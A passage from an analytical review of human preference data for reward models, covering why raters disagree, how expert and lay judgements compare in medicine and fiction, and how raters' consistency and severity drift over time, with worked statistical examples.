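Because of the overlaps, we can only give bounds for how often response style and refusals contributed to disagreement. Style contributed in between 38% and 82% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and at least 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Refusals contributed in 20% to 45% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref but at most 8% in HelpSteer2. These percentages probably come from the samples of 50. If so, 4% is two pairs.

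Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than annotators' errors, with over 75% of it influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. This is probably too confident, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, which don't show whether a rater was paying attention. If someone clicks at random when one answer is much longer than the other, the disagreement will look like a dispute over length. Their "genuine errors" are also mistakes in the answers, not mistakes by the raters. Raters may disagree over these because one of them missed the mistake, or because both saw it and one thought it unimportant.

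Raters' own explanations don't settle how much style influences their choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify raters' written justifications, and only 5.9% mentioned style, such as politeness (length and complexity were counted separately). But the guidelines told raters to focus on substance, and people don't always know or admit that they preferred an answer for its layout.

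Ordinary reward models are poor at identifying these disputes. In theory, a Bradley–Terry model should give two answers similar scores when raters are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between scores could identify strongly disputed pairs, using a measure on which guessing gives 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models trained on majority choices scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and training on every individual judgement brought no real improvement. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer reached 0.615 and 0.582. A language model acting as judge was also poor at identifying disputes, naming a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters diverged and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

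### Telling the causes apart

Four different things can split a vote. A rater may make an error, such as missing a false claim, and would change the judgement on seeing it. The prompt may be ambiguous, so that raters who read it differently would agree if the user had been clearer. Raters who understand the prompt in the same way may still differ in taste, as they do over length, or in values, as they do over whether a chatbot should refuse. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that dataset builders should remove only the errors. (A rater may also have no opinion: in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), one person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100.)

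When raters split 50–50 on a pair of answers, everyone may be guessing, half may firmly prefer each answer, or everyone may see a tie that the form doesn't let them record. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one forced choice per anonymous rater can't distinguish these cases, however many people vote.

Asking the same people again does part of the job. If everyone is guessing, raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If there are two firm camps, they contradict each other half the time and themselves never. In general,

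$$\text{lasting disagreement} = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater gives two different answers. If those rates are 30% and 20%, lasting disagreement is 0.2, on a scale where two equal and immovable camps score 1. Offering a "tie" option then shows how many people had no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested all this only on synthetic data, and raters who remember their first answer would spoil it. Real raters do contradict themselves, though: in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people asked again after three days chose the same side 68.0% of the time.

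Asking raters the same question again can't show whether they disagree because of taste, values or a misreading they repeat. Having people review their disagreements helps. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, subjective differences and compatible answers that were both correct. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Discussion probably inflates agreement somewhat, because people give way to colleagues,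 but these results are good evidence that many disagreements don't come from deep differences between raters.

Differences in taste and values should also affect a person's ratings consistently across items, unlike careless mistakes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted disagreement, and it attributes disagreements among the psychiatrists in its own study to their different clinical frameworks. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses information about raters' subgroups to keep this kind of disagreement while removing careless labels. The method depends on knowing which groups matter, and it can still mistake a lone rater's unusual taste for carelessness. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses a cruder rule that treats dissent by two or more raters as less likely to be noise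 than dissent by one.

There is also some evidence of random error. Bai and colleagues' reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, most likely because some of the workers' mistakes cancelled out in training.

In most preference datasets, each rater judged a pair only once, and in many they had to pick a winner, so nobody can now work out how much of their disagreement was error. Researchers collecting new data could measure this fairly cheaply by gathering repeat judgements on a small calibration subset and single judgements on the rest, as Saravanan and colleagues propose.

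## Are experts better judges than crowdworkers?

Experts catch some mistakes that other people miss, but they don't usually agree with one another much more than crowdworkers do. For example, ten crowdworkers may all approve a dangerous answer because none of them knows it is dangerous, while two doctors may both see the danger and still disagree about whether the answer is acceptable.

Collecting more judgements helps with careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out as the dataset grows. But if most raters share a mistake, a reward model trained on more of their judgements will learn it more firmly.

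### The same answers, judged by both

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians marked each answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the team classed 44% of the answers as low-accuracy. Members of the public then rated a mixture of the model's answers and real doctors' answers without knowing which was which. They judged the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and showed a strong tendency to follow the advice.

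The low-accuracy label was loose enough to include answers that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes", so some of these answers may have contained no error for anyone to notice. The public also rated the high-accuracy answers above the doctors' own, which suggests that they could tell good answers from bad to some extent. Experts had a weakness too, since they rated the model's answers higher when they didn't know the source.

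In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had experts and lay people judge the same pairs of answers. They wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and collected an answer to each from GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. Ten dietitians judged the diet answers, and ten clinical psychologists judged the mental health answers. Ten lay users, hired through the research site Prolific, also judged each set, as did GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the lay users 80% of the time in both fields, but only 64% of the time with the dietitians and 60% with the psychologists.

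Lay and expert verdicts must therefore have differed fairly often. These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that the team compared one verdict per group on each of the 25 requests. If so, the two groups differed on at least four of the diet requests and five of the mental-health requests, and possibly on several more. The sample is small, but the experts' written reasons make the gap believable. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like this. It is less certain that the lay users did, because they only had to pick the better answer.

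Lay people may also use different criteria from experts. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), experts and lay users wrote their own criteria for answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts' criteria were mostly about facts and about preventing misconceptions that could do harm later. Lay users cared more about whether the answer was easy to use and well presented. These are reasonable concerns, since a patient who can't follow a correct answer gets little from it.

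*A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any gap between patients' and rheumatologists' preferences. Both groups ranked four systems' answers to 80 questions that patient organisations had chosen. Patients put Gemini 2.5 Pro first 59% of the time and rheumatologists 63%, and both groups most often put Google Search last. But the rheumatologists rated nearly all the answers as medically sound, so there were few errors for their training to help them catch.

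Experts and other readers differ most on fiction. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which ordinary readers favoured AI writing and literary experts favoured human writing, but the two groups read different texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave both kinds of reader the same texts. Writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and three AI models each imitated famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

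When the researchers only prompted the models, the MFA readers chose the AI excerpt as better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57% of the time. (The paper reports odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which look more dramatic because they divide the AI excerpt's odds by the human excerpt's.) The MFA readers also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08. Hiring another 500 general readers would have made their verdict more certain but no closer to the MFA readers'.

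The general readers were not necessarily wrong. Unlike them, the MFA readers marked down text that detection software could identify as AI-written, partly because of its clichés. The researchers then trained ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, which removed most of these habits. Both groups then preferred the AI excerpts for quality, the MFA readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The MFA readers had noticed a real difference in the text, but whether a cliché is a fault depends on the reader. They had also written the human excerpts (nobody judged their own), and their similar training may explain why they agreed with one another. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which probably draws on overlapping data, quotes a lay judge who complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences.

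Direct comparisons of expert and crowdworker judgements are hard to find for law and code. Lawyers and programmers probably catch errors that crowdworkers miss, but this is an inference from medicine and common sense.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* is an unusually detailed study of experts disagreeing about chatbot answers. Kiana Jafari and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, wrote prompts about mental health, on topics from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scoring guide and discussing practice ratings. Each then scored all 360 responses alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one. This produced 1,080 annotations of eight scores each.

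The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI ("boundaries and ethical disclaimers" in the paper), to 0.295, for active listening. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.223–0.556. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries and ethical disclaimers was −0.203, which is worse than chance.

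Jafari and colleagues also report that the psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous topics. Their scores were on average 0.598 points from their mean where a response risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 where it risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. However, the paper's table gives a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

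Interviews after the scoring turned up three different outlooks:

- Expert A put safety first and asked of every response, "could this hurt someone?" Responses that avoided harm generally passed, even if they would not have helped much, and A gave the highest scores overall.
- Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. To B, a safe response was still a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat and didn't come back.
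- Expert C put cultural context first and gave the lowest scores. A chatbot can't know who is reading or what support they have, so C wanted it to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

Few responses did what C wanted, and C gave 332 of the 360 a 2 for boundaries. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4.

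### Could the psychiatrists have settled it?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. The psychiatrists had already had a calibration session, and their disagreements came from their clinical philosophies, not from confusion about the guide. There may also be no correct answer to find, in which case the experts may simply give way to one another, and the agreed score will hide a legitimate difference. Averaging has a similar fault, because it may produce a score that no psychiatrist would defend.

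This is a good argument against averaging, but the evidence doesn't show that the disagreement can't be resolved. The dispute over boundaries seems to come partly from a badly defined question. A and C would probably agree on whether the chatbot says it is an AI in a response, and on whether it recommends seeing a professional. If the guide had listed those as separate questions, the psychiatrists' remaining disagreement would have been narrower: which of the two a chatbot must do. They would still differ in values on that point, but a developer could settle it openly as a matter of policy.

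The study had three raters, one for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. A second safety-first psychiatrist might have scored like C. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study can't show how much of the variation would have recurred on a second reading. Because the interviews came after the scoring, the psychiatrists may have described a philosophy that made sense of scores they had already given.

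The short texts probably added to the disagreement, because the psychiatrists saw only a single reply, with no history and no patient in front of them. Expert B remarked that raters have to imagine who is receiving the response and may imagine different people. Telling every rater the same things about the user could at least partly fix this, so the paper seems too pessimistic in treating it as a structural limit on this sort of evaluation.

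One of the paper's arguments for a coherent outlook may be backwards. C gave the highest scores for the severity and likelihood of harm, which the paper interprets as C finding the responses the most harmful as well as the least helpful. But the paper describes a scoring guide in which 1 is the worst score and 5 the best on every factor. If C followed the guide, C found the responses the least harmful.

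The low correlations also overstate the problem for most reward models, which learn from choices between two answers. The paper's version of the intraclass correlation counts a rater's general strictness as disagreement, but strictness cancels out when a rater compares two answers. If C had compared answers instead of scoring them, the row of 2s would mostly have become ties. A reward model trained on the scores themselves would still be affected by differences in strictness. Jafari and colleagues reasonably call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat it, since it shows that certified experts with a detailed guide and a training session can still give very different scores.

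### Where experts agree more

Agreement looks much better in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, where two graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time. The tasks came from 44 occupations, including law and nursing, and people from the relevant occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

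This figure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, and it isn't corrected for chance. Two graders guessing at random would score at least 50%, so the corrected agreement is at most about 0.42. In the 2024 study by Szymanski and colleagues, the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly not specialists, agreed about 73% of the time on everyday prompts. The professional tasks were much harder to judge, so expertise may have been needed to reach a similar level of agreement. But when people choose between two whole answers, their agreement rates seem to fall in the low seventies whether or not they are experts.

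Agreement can be much higher than this in clinical question-answering. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hired six physicians to assess 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians on each answer. The physicians judged some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) had ten physicians mark five models' answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer on the screen. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, medical experts ranked answers to questions about rare diseases.

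| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct, given a reference answer | Alpha 0.598 |
| Philipp and colleagues | How difficult the question is | Alpha 0.208 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Correctness, whole answer | Randolph's kappa 0.74 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Correctness, by sentence | Randolph's kappa 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Relevance, whole answer | Randolph's kappa 0.71 |
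| Bologna and colleagues | Relevance, by sentence | Randolph's kappa 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Whether the answer explains risks, whole answer | Randolph's kappa 0.24 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Whether the answer explains risks, by sentence | Randolph's kappa 0.27 to 0.43 |
| *MedBot vs RealDoc* | Correctness, comprehensibility, relevance and empathy, by ranking | Intraclass correlation 0.629 to 0.728 |
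| Kremer and colleagues | Answers from four systems, most of them sound | Intraclass correlation 0.109 |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Correctness, from 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation 0.204 |

These measures are not interchangeable. Randolph's kappa assumes that a guessing rater would use every label equally often, so it isn't lowered when one label is much more common than the others. The two raters in the earlier example, who agreed on 90 answers out of 100 but had a Cohen's kappa of 0.23, would have a Randolph's kappa of 0.80, so it is safer to compare scores within a study than between studies.

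The natural explanation is that experts agree when the question is narrow. The study by Philipp and colleagues fits this well, since the same ten physicians, judging the same questions without a calibration session, agreed far more about correctness than about difficulty. But the reference answer probably explains much of their agreement about correctness, and the answers were short because the questions came from flashcards with a single blank to fill. The physicians could also abstain when they lacked the expertise, and the agreement figures leave those cases out. Their median abstention rate rose from under 3% on the easiest questions to nearly 14% on the hardest.

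The experiment by Bologna and colleagues is a better test because it varied the size of the text but kept the physicians and criteria the same. Rating one sentence at a time raised agreement on correctness but sharply reduced it on relevance. A physician can check a single claim against medical knowledge, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement about whether an answer explained the risks was low either way, perhaps because the physicians had to notice what was missing. A narrow question therefore helps only if the part the rater looks at contains what is needed to answer it.

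The narrowness of a question only partly explains how well experts agree on it. The psychiatrists agreed poorly on correctness, which ought to be one of the narrower factors in their guide, while the experts in *MedBot vs RealDoc* agreed reasonably well even about empathy. Those experts compared answers from GPT-4, practising physicians and a much weaker model, BioMistral 7B, so the answers probably differed a lot in quality. The rheumatologists who agreed so little were comparing answers that were nearly all good. In *GDPval*, too, graders agreed most about the weakest models.

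Expert agreement is likely to fall as models improve, even if the experts are as careful as before. This is awkward for reward modelling, because two answers from a strong current policy are often close in quality. High agreement on an older or more mixed set of answers is not good evidence that experts will agree on such close pairs.

### Do expert labels train a better reward model?

None of this shows that expert judgements produce a better reward model. To test this directly, researchers could have experts and crowdworkers label the same pairs of answers, train an otherwise identical reward model on each set of labels, and compare the two models on new answers. A published experiment of this kind is hard to find. Szymanski and colleagues suggest tuning models on their experts' judgements but leave it to future work. HelpSteer3-Preference uses specialists for science and code and ordinary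 raters for general prompts, so any difference between the resulting reward models could come from the prompts rather than the raters.

Choosing a standard for comparing the two reward models would be difficult. If other experts judge the new answers, the expert-trained model has an advantage, and in fiction the result would depend almost entirely on whose taste counted. A fairer test for medicine would be to plant known errors in otherwise good answers and measure how often each model preferred the flawed version. The two models should also cost the same to train. Szymanski and colleagues paid their lay users $12 an hour, and specialists often charge many times that, so the crowd-trained model could have far more labels. The extra labels would reduce random error but would not help with errors that most lay people miss.

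Expert labels probably help when the experts know something that changes the verdict, but without such a test we don't know how much. A reward model may not learn to recognise a subtle medical error from a few thousand labels, even if the labels are very good.

### When to pay for experts

The case for experts is strongest where a wrong answer can look good to a non-specialist. This is clearly true of medical and dietary advice, and probably true of legal and financial advice, although there is less evidence for those. In these fields it makes sense to ask experts mainly whether the claims are correct, to let them abstain outside their speciality, and to give them a reference answer where one exists. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians took about 460 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence, compared with 240 seconds to rate it as a whole. But rating three sentences instead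 of six gave very similar results at roughly half the cost.

Experts are also worth paying for when other experts will use the result, as with a legal draft for a law firm or a story for a literary magazine. The MFA readers' preferences would be a poor guide to what the general public wants from a story.

The case for using experts is much weaker for tone, clarity and everyday helpfulness, where they have no obvious advantage over the people who will read the answer. When experts disagree about what a chatbot ought to do, as the three psychiatrists did, a developer who hires only one adopts that person's outlook without knowing it. The developer needs to hire several experts, record their outlooks before they start scoring, and decide which outlook the product should follow.

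## Do raters stay consistent with themselves over time?

Many raters give a different answer when they unknowingly judge the same item a second time, and some gradually change how they judge over the course of a project. Nearly all the evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging translations, tweets and school essays, because very few people have published such measurements for reward-model data.

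A rater's momentary inconsistencies are random, so they tend to average out over many judgements. Drift is a change in how a rater judges over time, and there are four kinds.

| Change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary inconsistency | Judgements vary with no trend | One poem gets 4 and then 3, another gets 3 and then 4 |
| Severity drift | The rater becomes harsher or more lenient about everything | Every poem gets a point less in May than in March |
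| Fatigue | The rater makes more slips or takes shortcuts | The rater stops checking facts near the end of a shift |
| Changing criteria | Grading alters the rater's idea of a good answer | After twenty goldfish poems, the rater starts to care more about originality than rhyme |
| Changed instructions | The developer alters the guidelines | From Monday, raters must prefer the shorter of two tied answers |

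### How often raters contradict themselves

The simplest test is to show raters the same item again without telling them. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) did this in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, with students whose judgements of machine translations were meant to train a reward model for a translation system. Sixteen students scored single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose between two. The students' agreement with their own earlier judgements averaged a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 for scores and 0.51 for choices, but the difference was not statistically significant.

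Raters were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again with the two responses in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient test, since two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, but random raters would not have been that close on every repeat.

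In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for contradictions. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, they score how harmful a request to a chatbot is, from 0 to 100. The team used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of closely matching items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. Raters were inconsistent on 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

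The greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100 also comes from PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues think the scores show that the rater had no real opinion. That is plausible, but PRISM raters saw replies from up to four models at once, so the scores may also have depended on the other replies.

Neither rate reliably estimates how often raters make errors. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers expected different scores on four of them. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29.2% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points. The share ranged from 11% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 42% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0.

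In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same answer, so some of the others may have deserved different scores. The inconsistency rate was 54.9% in a much larger set of PRISM pairs, but that set probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, which people should score differently.

### Does filtering remove noise or a viewpoint?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of dropping the least consistent raters. They repeatedly drew panels of five people from PluriHarms and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

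The more consistent half of raters also scored requests 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only noise, it would push scores up about as often as down. A developer who kept only the more consistent raters would therefore be choosing a stricter standard of harm, and a chatbot trained on their labels would probably refuse more requests.

The link may partly result from how the team measured consistency. They sorted requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, relative to that person's scores on random sets of requests. They did not use repeated items for this test. By this measure, someone who scores every request about weapons near 100 looks consistent, while someone who thinks half of those requests are harmless curiosity looks inconsistent and also has a lower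 average. The filter may therefore remove people who make finer distinctions along with people who click at random.

The 18.6% figure may also be too high. The paper's appendix reports that 17 labels flipped when only consistent raters voted, and 11 when only inconsistent raters voted. Together these add up to almost 19% of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, while 17 flips alone would be about 11%. The dataset's creators also looked for requests that divide people, which makes narrow majorities more likely.

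Exact repeats would show whether the lenient raters hold a stable opinion. If they do, dropping them removes a viewpoint from the data. Kreutzer and colleagues did filter on exact repeats, and keeping only the most self-consistent raters increased agreement between raters from an alpha of 0.28 to 0.51 for scores (after adjusting for each rater's use of the scale) and from 0.24 to 0.39 for choices. But it left only 8 of the 16 scorers and 5 of the 14 choosers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether a filter like this improves a chatbot's reward model.

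### Falling agreement and fatigue

Agreement between raters can fall substantially during a project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is excellent by a common rule of thumb, so a team that reported only the overall figure would have missed the decline.

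Abdulmumin and colleagues argue that timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. However, timing is confounded with batch. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, when the students also had weeks of labelling behind them and the end of the semester approaching. The data can't show which of these lowered agreement.

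The kappa of 0.98 is suspiciously high. It had already fallen to 0.80 for tweets labelled between a minute and an hour apart, and people's standards don't usually change that much in half an hour. Three raters who stayed within a minute of each other for 901 tweets were probably sitting together. The software hid their labels from one another, but they may have discussed the difficult tweets. If so, the first batches looked better than they were.

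The study's evidence for fatigue is also weak. In later batches, the students more often gave the same label several times in a row, which the team interprets as working on autopilot. But the average run of identical labels grew only from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, and runs would average about 1.6 if tweets with the dataset's overall mix of labels were in random order. A small change in the mix of tweets could explain the increase. The students also worked faster over time, but their speed had no clear link with agreement.

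Judging a tweet's sentiment is much simpler than judging a chatbot's advice, so agreement may fall by a different amount when raters judge advice. The study also measured disagreement between students, and no student labelled the same tweet twice. If all three had become harsher at the same rate, kappa could have stayed high throughout.

Other evidence on fatigue is suggestive. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in the second half of their session. However, the dataset had over 2,500 annotators, and searching that many people for the largest falls will turn up a few by chance.

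Mou and colleagues also cite an exercise in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. This could be severity drift, because a reader who treats more scans as suspicious will clear fewer healthy ones and may also catch more cancers.

### Criteria that change through grading

Some drift happens because raters learn from the work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine people who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen to write and test criteria for judging outputs. Most judged a model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

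Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. Two had started with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, and marked outputs as bad if even one wasn't. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were proper nouns. Another began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", which the original rule did not cover. This participant said, "it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that people can't fully define their criteria before seeing the outputs.

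Criteria drift isn't necessarily bad, since the later criteria may be better, but it leaves a dataset that mixes judgements made under both old and new criteria. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades, despite no longer thinking it was bad. High self-consistency can therefore hide a change of mind. These participants were developing their own criteria, so they had more freedom to change them than a hired rater with a fixed guide.

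Raters can still interpret an unchanged guide differently over time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart, using the same seven labels, which the expert had written. Even so, kappa between the expert's own sets of labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, while kappa for where segments began was 0.47 to 0.73. This was one person doing an unusually interpretive task, so it is probably close to a worst case.

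Sometimes the developer changes the criteria, as the HelpSteer2 team did when it clarified its guidelines while collecting data. Combining judgements made under different instructions trains the reward model on a mixture of standards, even if the raters worked carefully. Developers can avoid much of the confusion by recording which version of the guidelines applied to each judgement.

### Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

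Exam boards have studied severity drift for decades, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on which day someone marked the essay. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the rater together. A version in which severity can change over time is

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_{jt} - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives essay $n$ a score of $k$ in period $t$. The essay's quality is $\theta_n$, the rater's severity in that period is $\alpha_{jt}$, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get from a score of $k-1$ to $k$. All three are in logits (log-odds units). In the ordinary model, each rater has a single severity, $\alpha_j$, for the whole project.

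Suppose the steps on a scale from 1 to 5 have difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. An essay of quality 0.5 gets an average score of 3.46 from a rater whose severity is 0. If that rater's severity rises to 0.5, the average falls to 3.00. If the final score is the mean of two raters' scores and only one of them drifts, that score falls by 0.23.

Results from real essays are mixed. In *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2000), Congdon and McQueen followed 16 raters who scored writing by 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. Ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Congdon and McQueen therefore questioned using a single severity estimate for the whole period to correct pupils' results.

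In *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, their 2011 study of England's national writing test for 14-year-olds, Leckie and Baird found that individual raters' severity rose and fell over time, but they found no significant evidence of a steady trend. These fluctuations hardly change final scores on average, especially when several raters contribute to each score. They can still matter to a student near a grade boundary whose only rater is scoring more harshly than usual that day.

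Chatbot developers could also use the Rasch model for absolute ratings, but new batches often contain answers from a newer policy, so a rise in the average score may mean that the chatbot has improved or that the raters have become more lenient. The model can distinguish between the two only if raters score some of the same answers in different periods.

### Which kinds of drift reach the reward model?

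Like the psychiatrists' differences in strictness, a constant shift in severity cancels out when a rater judges two answers side by side. At time $t$, the difference between A and B is

$$(\theta_A - \alpha_t) - (\theta_B - \alpha_t) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

A rater who would once have scored two poems 4 and 3 might now score them 3 and 2, but would still rank the first one higher. A reward model trained on the scores rather than the ranking would treat the lower scores as a drop in the poems' quality.

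A shift in a rater's standards may not cancel out if a developer builds a comparison from separate ratings, because the rater may have scored one answer before the shift and the other after it. Even in direct comparisons, a rater can become more willing to say "much better" without changing which answers they prefer. A loss that weights pairs by preference strength would then give that rater's later judgements more influence.

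Kreutzer and colleagues corrected for stable differences in severity by rescaling each person's scores to the same average and spread. This raised agreement on the five-point ratings from an alpha of 0.23 to 0.28. This method does not correct for drift unless the developer rescales each period separately, which also removes any real improvement in the answers.

If a rater changes how much weight they give each criterion, both their ratings and their choices can change, even when the answers stay the same. Suppose answer A scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for style, while B scores 3 and 5. A rater who gives accuracy 70% of the weight and style 30% rates A 4.1 and B 3.6, and chooses A. If the rater later gives accuracy only 40%, A gets 3.2 and B gets 4.2, and the rater chooses B.

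If a rater who prefers A 73% of the time gets tired and starts to guess at random on one pair in five, A's share falls to about 68%. In a Bradley–Terry model, that shrinks the gap between the two scores from 1 to 0.77. A still scores higher, but the reward model learns a weaker preference than the rater has.

Tired or distressed raters may all start to favour the same kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, each answer's reward depends on the rater's state, so the reward model learns from preference probabilities averaged over the raters' states. In one illustration, 20% of judgements come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose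 the comforting answer. This shifts an even split to 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting answer and adds about 0.12 to its reward advantage. With the KL penalty's β at 0.1, an ideally trained policy would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias, because they would share it.

This is a hypothesis with invented numbers, so the mathematics shows only that a small shared bias could matter, not that one exists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

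### Hidden repeats and anchor items

Developers can detect most drift with hidden repeats, which are items that a rater judges a second time without knowing it. The gap between the two judgements matters. A repeat after a day or so shows mostly momentary inconsistency, while a repeat after a month shows inconsistency and drift together. If $D$ is the share of choices that a rater reverses,

$$\text{reversals due to drift} \approx D_{\text{month}} - D_{\text{day}}$$

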